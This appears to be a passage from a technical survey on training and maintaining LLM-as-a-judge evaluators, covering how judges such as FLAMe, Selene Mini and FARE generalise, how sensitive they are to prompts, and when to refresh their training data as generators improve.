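FLAMe was the first large attempt to avoid this narrowness through training data. Vu and colleagues trained it on 102 tasks and tested it on eleven benchmarks held out of training. The basic version, without their later tuning for RewardBench, beat PaLM-2-24B, the model it started from, on nine of the eleven. It tied at comparing paraphrases and was 0.6 points worse at comparing poems.

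Most of the improvement came from RewardBench, text continuations, ratings of summaries, and LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether a document supports a claim. The other seven benchmarks changed by between −0.6 and +5.9 points. With only 256 sampled examples per task, any one of those changes could be due to chance, but five of the seven were gains, which is mildly encouraging.

Some of the large gains on new data came on familiar tasks. FLAMe's score on LLM-AggreFact rose from 54.8 to 81.1, but its training included at least a dozen other fact-checking datasets. Its result on rating summaries is more informative. Vu and colleagues trained FLAMe on comparisons of summaries from one dataset and saved that dataset's ratings for the test, where the score rose from 13.3 to 48.0. GPT-4 scored 46.5. FLAMe had already been trained to rate other kinds of text, so the new part was applying ratings to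 summaries. That is a modest kind of generalisation, but JudgeLM and PandaLM had shown little sign of it.

*Atla Selene Mini* reports results on eleven benchmarks that it calls out-of-distribution. The average rose from 0.660 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 0.756. By evaluation task, the averages were:

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Selene Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating (correlation) | 0.47 | 0.65 |
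| Pairwise comparison (accuracy) | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Classification (accuracy) | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Selene Mini was trained on all three evaluation tasks, so these benchmarks test it on new datasets rather than new tasks. The scoring counts an unreadable verdict as wrong, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write verdicts in the expected form.

Two further tests changed both the subject and the criteria, and used experts' labels. In the medical test, the judge read conversations between a medical chatbot and a simulated patient, and answered questions such as whether the chatbot had covered the relevant medical history. Selene Mini was 74% accurate, compared with 64% for Llama. In the other test, the judge looked for hallucinations in answers about companies' financial documents, and Selene Mini was 71.7% accurate, compared with 66.4% for Llama. Both models received the same prompts,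 with no examples. Selene Mini also kept its lead over Llama on RewardBench when Atla rewrote the prompt in other formats, including Markdown and JSON. Selene Mini largely avoided the brittleness of the 2023 judges.

FARE has the most complete comparison with its starting models. For the smaller version, FARE-8B, there are two natural comparisons. One is the model Xu and colleagues started from, which was the base Qwen3-8B model after a first round of judge training. The other is the ordinary Qwen3-8B chat model, which a developer who didn't want to train anything would use.

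| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | FARE-8B's starting point | Ordinary Qwen3-8B | FARE-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 | 48.3 | 52.3 | 55.7 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 50.5 | 57.1 | 40.6 | 43.6 | 51.1 |
| PPE Correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 60.5 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| RM-Bench | 89.9 | 90.5 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| When2Call (tool use) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 59.7 | 64.8 | 80.3 |
| ProcessBench (wrong steps) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 38.3 | 56.7 | 63.5 |
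| VerifyBench | 92.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.2 |
| VerifyBench, hard part | 83.6 | 85.1 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 78.4 |

Both judges score higher than the models they were trained from on all eight benchmarks. But even after training on 2.5 million examples, FARE-8B scores slightly lower than the ordinary Qwen3-8B chat model on PPE Correctness (pairs with one objectively correct answer), RM-Bench and the main part of VerifyBench, which tests verification against a reference answer.

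The biggest gains are in tool use and finding wrong steps, which FARE's training covered closely. The tool-use gain isn't a held-out result, because the training set includes pairs from the benchmark's makers. The gain on ProcessBench, which tests finding wrong steps, is better evidence. FARE-20B improved by 11 to 12 points on the two hardest collections of problems but by only 8 on MATH, a collection it had trained on, so it had not just learned to recognise familiar questions.

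Xu and colleagues also used FARE-20B to judge the quality of software tests. Its consistent accuracy was 11.7 points higher than gpt-oss-20B's. Further training on 15,000 pairs about code added 10.5 points, so the earlier, broad training accounted for about half of the total improvement.

Every evaluation task in the table's benchmarks was also in the training data. The results therefore support the claim that a judge trained on many tasks can do the same tasks on new, and sometimes harder, data, but they don't show that it can learn a new form of judging by itself.

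### Selene Mini on JudgeBench

Xu and colleagues also report Selene Mini's scores on the pairwise benchmarks they used for FARE. It scored 21.1% on JudgeBench and 12.4% on ReasoningJudgeBench. Both benchmarks use consistent accuracy, on which random guessing scores 25%, so Selene Mini did worse than chance on both, even though it does well on eleven other benchmarks.

The likeliest cause is answer-order bias. Suppose the judge follows position on a share s of the pairs, and on the rest gives a consistent verdict that is right with probability c. Its consistent accuracy is

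(1 − s) · c

If c is 0.5, a score of 21.1% means that s is about 58%. The judge's plain accuracy would still be 50%, no better than guessing, and it loses further points because its guesses follow the order of the answers.

Other results fit this account. On PPE Correctness, which shows each pair in one order only, Selene Mini scored 53.3%, barely above guessing. Feng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from which Atla trained Selene Mini, gave inconsistent verdicts on 57% of hard pairs. Yet Selene Mini reached 56.0% on When2Call, which also uses consistent accuracy, so it doesn't choose by position on every task. It presumably does so mainly on pairs where it can't identify the right answer.

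Output format could explain part of the low score if many verdicts were unreadable. It probably isn't the main cause, because Selene Mini scored 71.9% on RM-Bench in the same comparison.

Size alone doesn't explain Selene Mini's weakness on JudgeBench, since J1-8B, a judge trained with reinforcement learning that has as many parameters, scored 42.0%. On single ratings of chat answers, Selene Mini is about level with FARE-8B, with correlations of 0.613 and 0.584 on two benchmarks against FARE-8B's 0.611 and 0.616. FARE-8B is far ahead only on reasoning, where it had a great deal of training data. Too little training in judging hard reasoning could plausibly explain Selene Mini's weakness, but so could a weak starting model. Xu and colleagues give no JudgeBench score for the Llama model before it was trained as a judge, so the training may have lowered the score or simply failed to raise it.

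Atla calls Selene Mini a general-purpose evaluator, which is fair if it means that the judge performs three evaluation tasks, follows unfamiliar criteria and handles reworded prompts, but misleading if users take it to include hard mathematics or code. Selene Mini responds to new instructions, so Huang and colleagues' diagnosis doesn't fit it, but their complaint about tests chosen by a judge's own makers still applies. A developer would do better to list the evaluation tasks and subjects on which the judge has beaten its starting model, and to say how hard the questions were.

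### Adding and removing evaluation tasks

Experiments from 2026 address the question more directly by changing the evaluation tasks in the training set. Zangooei and colleagues did this for their six yes-or-no criteria. For each labelled answer, a model wrote a second answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. Another model checked the pair in both orders. The researchers could then use the same material to train a judge to label single answers, compare pairs, or do both. They tested every judge on labelling single answers.

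| Training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 74.5 |
| Pairwise only | 75.9 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Both together | 90.4 |
| Two separate judges with merged weights | 86.6 |

Pairwise training alone improved the judge by only 1.4 points, compared with 13.4 from training on single answers, even though the criterion and the questions were the same. For tool-call parameters, pairwise training made the judge slightly worse.

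But the pairwise examples did help alongside the others, adding 2.5 points. Some of that may come simply from having more data. Zangooei and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, which is easiest to follow with a single parameter θ. Let the loss on single answers be a(θ − θ₁)² and the loss on pairs be b(θ − θ₂)², and let w be the share of single-answer examples. Training on both together leads to

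θ = (w·a·θ₁ + (1 − w)·b·θ₂) / (w·a + (1 − w)·b)

Each task pulls the parameter towards its own best value, more strongly when its loss is more steeply curved. If b is near zero, θ stays at θ₁ and the pairs do no harm. In a real model, this happens separately in a huge number of directions. Merging two trained judges, by contrast, moves every parameter the same fraction of the way from one judge to the other.

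A second evaluation task is therefore worth adding when its best parameter values are close to the first task's and its loss is steep in the directions that determine how the judge applies the criterion. Pairs made from the same labelled answers should meet both conditions. Prometheus 2 reports that merging separately trained models worked better than joint training, but it used pairs and ratings that were collected separately. The two results are compatible if the benefit of joint training depends on how closely the tasks' examples correspond.

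Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested transfer in the other direction with models that judge images. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on six datasets of yes-or-no questions about single images. They then tested whether it could choose the better of two images, based on either how well it matched a description or how safe it was.

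| | Matching the description | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| SFT on all six datasets | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on all six | 60.6 | 82.2 |

SFT raised the model's score on yes-or-no safety questions from 72.8 to 89.5 but made it much worse at comparing images for safety. Using six datasets did not prevent this decline, because none of them contained a comparison. Reinforcement learning improved the model's score on safety comparisons by nine points.

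Wu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with teaching the underlying logic of judging. But their reinforcement-learned judges also wrote out their reasoning first, while the SFT judges seem to have learned only labels. An SFT judge trained on written critiques might have transferred better. They also didn't run the comparison test on a judge trained on one dataset, so the result doesn't show whether training on six helped.

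On the original yes-or-no tasks, training on all six datasets beat training on one for four of the six tasks under SFT. Under reinforcement learning, it did better on three of the six, and the differences were small in both directions. Multi-task training at least does little harm to performance on the tasks it includes.

Most of the accuracy a judge gains from tuning can disappear on new data, even when the evaluation task stays the same. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, tuning the embedding-based judge on preference data raised its accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind from 0.623 to 0.764. On four outside benchmarks, accuracy rose by 0.03 to 0.06, and on RewardBench it fell by 0.028.

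Developers who rely on SFT should include training examples of every evaluation task the judge will do. Counting on transfer from a related task is risky, and the judge may even perform worse than the model it started from.

### New rubrics and new prompts

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models' scores reflect what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 questions, models wrote four answers in clearly different styles, varying features such as formality, length and technicality. A model then wrote four versions of the question, each suited to one of the answers. For instance, a question about armed robbery becomes a request for a precise legal definition in one version and for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop in another. The four answers stay the same across versions, so a reward model can't succeed by always preferring one style.

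The best of 24 reward models chose the better-suited answer in 70.0% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The highest score for picking the right answer out of four was 49.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Language models wrote both the questions and the answers, and people checked only a fifth of the instances, so some of the errors counted against the models may be debatable. Still, these scores are low for models that do very well elsewhere. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores 96.4 on RewardBench, chose correctly in 68.0% of pairs.

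Its predecessor on the same base model reached 64.7%, so the far larger training set added about three points here, compared with nearly 17 on the average of seven other benchmarks. More preference data of the usual kind seems to teach a reward model what people like in general, but little about how that changes from one request to another. A judge that reads an explicit rubric has an easier task, but its training set can have the same gap if all its rubrics contain much the same criteria.

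Strong general models also struggle with narrow criteria. When Mikhailov and colleagues asked judges for separate verdicts on several criteria in English, GPT-5 agreed with the human label in 58.9% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.3%. Always giving the most common label for each criterion would score 65.4%. Both models beat that strategy on macro-F1, which weights rare and common labels equally, so their verdicts carried some information about the human labels. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this, and without the baseline would also overrate the models.

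Newer models can also be sensitive to the prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared a base prompt with a short and a long alternative, on cases where the right verdict was mostly clear. Most models' scores changed by about a point, but with the long prompt GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 97.4% to 93.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 98.1% to 93.7%. GPT-5.6 Terra went from rejecting about 9 right answers to rejecting 56, and still accepted about 22 wrong ones, so the long prompt made it stricter without helping it catch more wrong answers. A format test should therefore count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately.

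### Consistency, and the scores of prompted models

SAGE, a test suite by Feng and colleagues, needs no labels, so it suits subjects without an answer key. It has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from models of very different ability, and in the hard version they all come from one model. For each question, the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders.

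Fine-tuning usually made judges more consistent on this suite, but their consistency was low to begin with. Skywork-Critic, the most consistent of the six fine-tuned judges, still gave inconsistent verdicts on 44% of the hard pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no judge training, did so on 25%.

A judge can be perfectly consistent without being accurate, for example by calling every pair a tie. However, the suite counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all the judge's preferences to fit one ranking, and at least that many must be wrong. Across thirteen prompted models, inconsistency also closely tracked the error rate on a labelled benchmark. Feng and colleagues didn't check whether this holds for fine-tuned judges, and training against order bias could easily make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

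They also compared models' ratings with their pairwise verdicts on the same answers. GPT-5 was the most consistent model on both versions. Its ratings and verdicts agreed 78% of the time on the easy version but only 42% on the hard one. Tied ratings may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, a good pairwise score is weak evidence that a model will rate hard answers well, whether or not it has been fine-tuned.

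The best prompted models have meanwhile moved far ahead on hard reasoning. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 prompted models in March and April 2026. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the label in 96.4% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 95.6%, compared with 64.3% for FARE-20B. FARE-20B's score comes from the stricter consistent measure, but that can't account for the full 32-point gap, since Llama-3.3-70B lost only 16 points between the two measures when Qian and colleagues tested it.

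Even when judges have broad ability, their rank on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict their rank on another. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, and more than half of the models moved four or more places between benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels come from human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer who chose it to check mathematics or code because of its MT-Bench rank would have picked one of the worst judges tested.

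## Updating the data for new questions and stronger models

A judge's training data eventually becomes outdated, though choosing recent datasets delays this. Users ask new questions, and better models answer them, probably with fewer obvious mistakes. The rules may change too. *PromptOps* (2026), a paper on maintaining judges' prompts, lists changes in an application's policies among the causes of "judge drift", a gradual loss of agreement with human evaluators. Even if the rubric and the evaluation task stay the same, a judge can become less accurate as the questions and answers it receives change.

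### The shelf-life experiments

Singh and colleagues studied this by varying the questions and the generators separately. They took questions with known answers from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. Nine generators answered each question 20 times, and their success rates fell into two separate groups. On mathematics, the four weak generators got 17 to 26% of attempts right, and the five strong ones got 42 to 50%. The strong models were mostly newer or larger.

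Each pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same generator. The weak and strong training sets covered the same questions, so only the answers differed. Each set had 70,000 mathematics pairs or 10,000 multiple-choice pairs. The team trained judges from three base models with SFT, DPO or both, and never trained a judge on its own base model's answers.

These are the consistent accuracy scores of the largest judge, Mistral-24B, on mathematics questions it had not seen, after training with SFT and DPO together:

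| | Tested on weak models' answers | Tested on strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on weak models' answers | 71.41 | 65.21 |
| Trained on strong models' answers | 68.52 | 71.14 |

The main measures are differences between these scores:

- Future-proofing is how the judge trained on weak answers does on strong answers compared with weak ones: 65.21 − 71.41 = −6.20.
- Refresh advantage is what training on strong answers adds when the test also uses strong answers: 71.14 − 65.21 = 5.93.
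- Backward compatibility is what training on strong answers does to the score on weak answers: 68.52 − 71.41 = −2.89.

The results for all nine mathematics settings, in percentage points, were:

| Base model | Training | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
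| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Ministral-8B | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-24B | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

Every judge trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones. Retraining on strong answers always helped, and it helped most when the training included DPO. The paper's text attributes the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, but its raw scores show it came from Ministral-8B with both methods.

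The multiple-choice results, which exclude Llama, show the same pattern with smaller effects. Judges trained on weak answers lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points on strong ones, and retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points. Judges trained on strong answers did about as well on weak answers as judges trained on weak answers, or slightly better. Each test had 2,500 pairs, so a difference between two scores is uncertain by up to about three points. Any one of the multiple-choice drops could be due to chance, although scores fell in all six cases.

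### Are strong models' answers just harder to judge?

Before any judge training, the base models also did worse on strong models' mathematics answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Their average drop was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the judges trained on weak answers. The difficulty of judging strong models' answers could therefore account for nearly all of the negative future-proofing scores.

It can't explain the refresh advantage, because both judges in that comparison are evaluated on the same test. In eight of the nine mathematics settings, judges trained on strong answers also scored higher on strong answers than on weak ones, whereas untrained models scored higher on weak ones. On average, switching the training data from weak to strong answers raised scores on strong answers by 4.1 points and lowered scores on weak ones by 1.1.

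Part of the explanation may be that strong answers are better training material, whatever the judge later evaluates. The multiple-choice results fit this, since training on strong answers did little or no harm there on either test. On mathematics, the small losses on weak answers suggest that matching the training answers to the ones the judge will see also helps. A developer would have reason to retrain in either case, but a falling score on new answers doesn't by itself show that the training data is out of date.

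The strong generators date from 2024 and early 2025 and solved at most half of the mathematics problems, so current models outperform them by much more than they outperformed the weak generators. The experiments don't show whether a larger jump in generator strength reduces a judge's performance more.

### New questions

To separate the effect of new questions from that of new answers, Singh and colleagues also tested each judge on new answers to questions from its training set. In mathematics, judges did worse on unseen questions than on familiar ones in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the average drop across all 18 was 4.9 points. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for Mistral-24B trained on strong answers with both methods. Only Ministral-8B after SFT on strong answers did better on unseen questions, by 0.6 points. In all twelve multiple-choice comparisons, scores were lower on unseen questions,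 by 1.1 to 4.5 points.

The untrained models' scores on familiar and unseen questions differed by less than two points, so the two sets were about equally hard and difficulty doesn't explain the judges' results this time. The judges had probably memorised some answers, since all the pairs about one mathematics problem share the same correct result and the judges went through the training set three times.

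Singh and colleagues conclude that developers can gain a lot by training a judge on the questions it is likely to evaluate. This makes sense for a company that keeps scoring new models on the same internal questions. Such training helps little with new questions, and a developer who tests the judge on familiar questions will overestimate how well it handles new ones.

Stronger generators also require new, harder questions, because each pair needs a right answer and a wrong one. Qwen2-7B gave both right and wrong answers to 79% of the MMLU-Pro questions, but Llama-3.3-70B did so for only 34%. A generator that is right 99% of the time on each question would get all 20 attempts right on 82% of the questions, and those questions would yield no pairs.

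### Continuing training or starting again

A developer can continue training an existing judge on new answers instead of training a new judge. Singh and colleagues tried this on mathematics, using DPO.

| Training answers | Llama-3.1-8B: weak / strong | Ministral-8B: weak / strong | Mistral-24B: weak / strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak only | 39.4 / 33.9 | 56.4 / 54.9 | 68.6 / 65.4 |
| Weak, then strong | 40.1 / 37.2 | 55.3 / 54.8 | 66.8 / 66.1 |
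| Strong only | 39.6 / 40.9 | 57.2 / 59.2 | 66.3 / 69.7 |

In each cell, the first score is on weak models' answers and the second on strong models' answers.

For all three base models, judges trained only on strong answers had raw scores on those answers 3.7 to 4.3 points higher than judges given continued training. These scores don't support the paper's claim that the remaining benefit of starting again nearly disappears for the two Mistral-family judges. The paper also describes continued training as a more balanced way to adapt. It clearly helped Llama, but the Mistral-family judges became more balanced mainly by getting worse on weak answers.

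The comparison somewhat favours training from scratch, because those judges went through the strong answers three times and the continued judges went through them only once. But more passes might not have helped. The weak and strong sets share their questions, and continued training raised Ministral-8B's score on strong answers by 3.0 points when the questions were familiar but did not change it when they were unseen. The judge seems to have learned more about the old questions than about the new answers, which is another reason to collect new questions and new answers together.

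Continued training looks better when it adds a new subject. Xu and colleagues trained FARE-20B further on 15,000 code pairs, a set only 0.6% of the size of FARE's original training set. They sampled the pairs at random from the AceCoder dataset, did one round of rejection sampling, and then trained for three passes. The resulting judge, FARE-20B-Code, gained 10.5 points at judging software tests and beat the much larger gpt-oss-120B on average across three coding tasks.

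This is good evidence that a small, focused dataset can extend a broad judge. However, Xu and colleagues don't report training gpt-oss-20B on the same pairs, so FARE's earlier training may not have been necessary. They also don't report whether FARE-20B-Code got worse at its other tasks.

### How much old data to keep

Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, measured this kind of forgetting in a judge that marks cases as critical or not for a company's audits. They trained it on about 65,000 examples that people had checked, then updated it with four batches of newer ones. One fixed test used 2,634 earlier cases, and another used 894 later cases, in which the share of critical cases was substantially different. Recall is the share of critical cases the judge catches, and F1 combines recall with the share of cases it marks as critical that really are.

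| Eight-billion-parameter judge | Earlier cases: recall / F1 | Later cases: recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 85.8 / 78.8 | 65.7 / 58.8 |
| SFT on each new batch | 72.5 / 77.4 | 57.6 / 64.0 |
| VERA | 86.0 / 79.1 | 72.7 / 66.1 |

After plain SFT, the judge missed more critical cases in both periods. Its F1 on the later cases still rose because it raised fewer false alarms, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have thought the update had worked.

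VERA mixes a few earlier examples into each update, a method called replay. It keeps 1% of the original data and 1% of each new batch, 747 examples in total for this judge. To choose them, it estimates each verdict's reliability from the judge's internal activations and picks the examples where that estimate was most wrong, such as those where a mistaken verdict looked reliable. VERA also penalises the judge's earlier mistakes and discourages large changes from the previous version, so its results can't be attributed to replay alone.

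The gain on later cases is also uncertain because the test appears to have been small. The recall figures are consistent with 99 critical cases, which would mean that VERA caught only seven more of them than the judge that was never updated.

A small replay set may not protect every subject. After similar updates on public preference data, VERA's judges improved on four pairwise benchmarks but lost accuracy on safety questions. Xu, Razak and colleagues recovered some of that accuracy with safety-focused replay, though results elsewhere were slightly worse.

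A developer could reasonably start by replaying 1 to 5% of the old data, drawn from every subject, evaluation task and verdict, and replay more if the judge gets worse at what it could already do. Answers from old generators are probably the least important to replay, since judges trained only on strong answers lost about a point on weak ones. The rest of the old data is worth storing for the next time the developer trains from scratch.

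### Judges that keep up with a model in training

If a judge supplies the reward for training a generator, the judge's own training data can go out of date within a single run. As the generator improves, its answers to a prompt become more alike, and if the judge gives them all the same score, the generator gets no signal to learn from.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) tests whether the judge should train on the generator's latest answers. An eight-billion-parameter model reads a group of eight answers and writes yes-or-no criteria, which a second, fixed model applies. After training both the criteria writer and the generator for one round, the researchers trained the writer again on either the generator's new answers or its original ones. The new answers improved the writer more, while the original answers sometimes made it worse. Training the generator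 with the updated writer also produced better results on all four writing and chat benchmarks.

The new answers need no labels of their own. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion earns a reward of

v(1 − v)

which has the same form as the variance of a right-or-wrong reward and is likewise highest at a half. This favours criteria that separate the answers, but they might separate them by something irrelevant. The researchers therefore apply the same criteria to older answers to the same prompt whose ranking is known, and reward agreement with that ranking. Across six benchmarks, the writer averaged 58.1 with both rewards, 56.9 without the ranked answers and 52.7 without the reward for separating answers. Old labelled data is therefore still useful for checking criteria written for new answers.

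Work on reward models also supports updating them. In J-Zero, the self-training loop described earlier, Chu and colleagues kept adapting the reward model to the newest version of the answer-writing model. The reward model's RM-Bench score rose from 92.61 to 93.95, mostly because of hard pairs, so following one generator did not damage its general ability. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports a similar benefit for robots. Refitting a reward model on a robot's own attempts between training rounds raised success on two tasks to 84% and 86%, 8 to 12 points higher than with a fixed reward model.

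Updating when the judge stops being informative may be better than updating at regular intervals. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a system that switches to training the rubric writer when rewards no longer separate the answers. The system produced more discriminating rubrics than the best fixed schedule, in fewer training steps.

### A refresh schedule

No published study seems to have compared complete maintenance schedules for judges, but these results suggest a workable one:

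1. Before the first training run, set aside two tests. One has fixed questions, answers and labels, and covers every evaluation task and the rarer verdicts. The other has fixed questions with an answer key, and the developer collects new answers to them from each important new generator. Neither set of questions ever enters training.
2. Run the second test when users start judging a new generator's answers, and give it to the judge's untrained base model as well. If the judge's score falls by clearly more than the base model's, collect new training data. If both fall equally, train a small trial judge on new answers to see whether refreshing helps.
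3. Collect new questions along with the new answers, and replace test questions that the new generators always get right.
4. Continue training, with some replay, when adding a subject or making a small correction. Start again when the generators have changed a great deal, when a new rubric contradicts many old labels, or when continued training improves results only on familiar questions.
5. Run both tests on the updated judge before replacing the old one.

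The completely fixed test shows whether an update has made the judge worse. It can't show that an unchanged judge is becoming outdated, because the judge's score on it will stay about the same. Both tests need to be large, because the four-point uncertainty of a 500-example test is as large as the average benefit of refreshing the mathematics data.

Changing to a newer base model requires the same tests. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax models as prompted judges and found no reliable improvement from one to the next. Average accuracy can also hide new mistakes. If two judges are each right on 80 of 100 cases, the newer one may still have introduced ten errors while correcting ten others. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) therefore looks for regressions, which are cases that an earlier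 version judged correctly and a later one gets wrong.

For judges that give ratings, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends comparing the old and new judges on a fixed set of examples from the subject being judged. If the new judge can no longer tell the answers apart, the developer shouldn't use it. If it ranks them differently, old and new scores aren't comparable, and the developer has to rescore the old answers. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, a simple numerical correction is enough.
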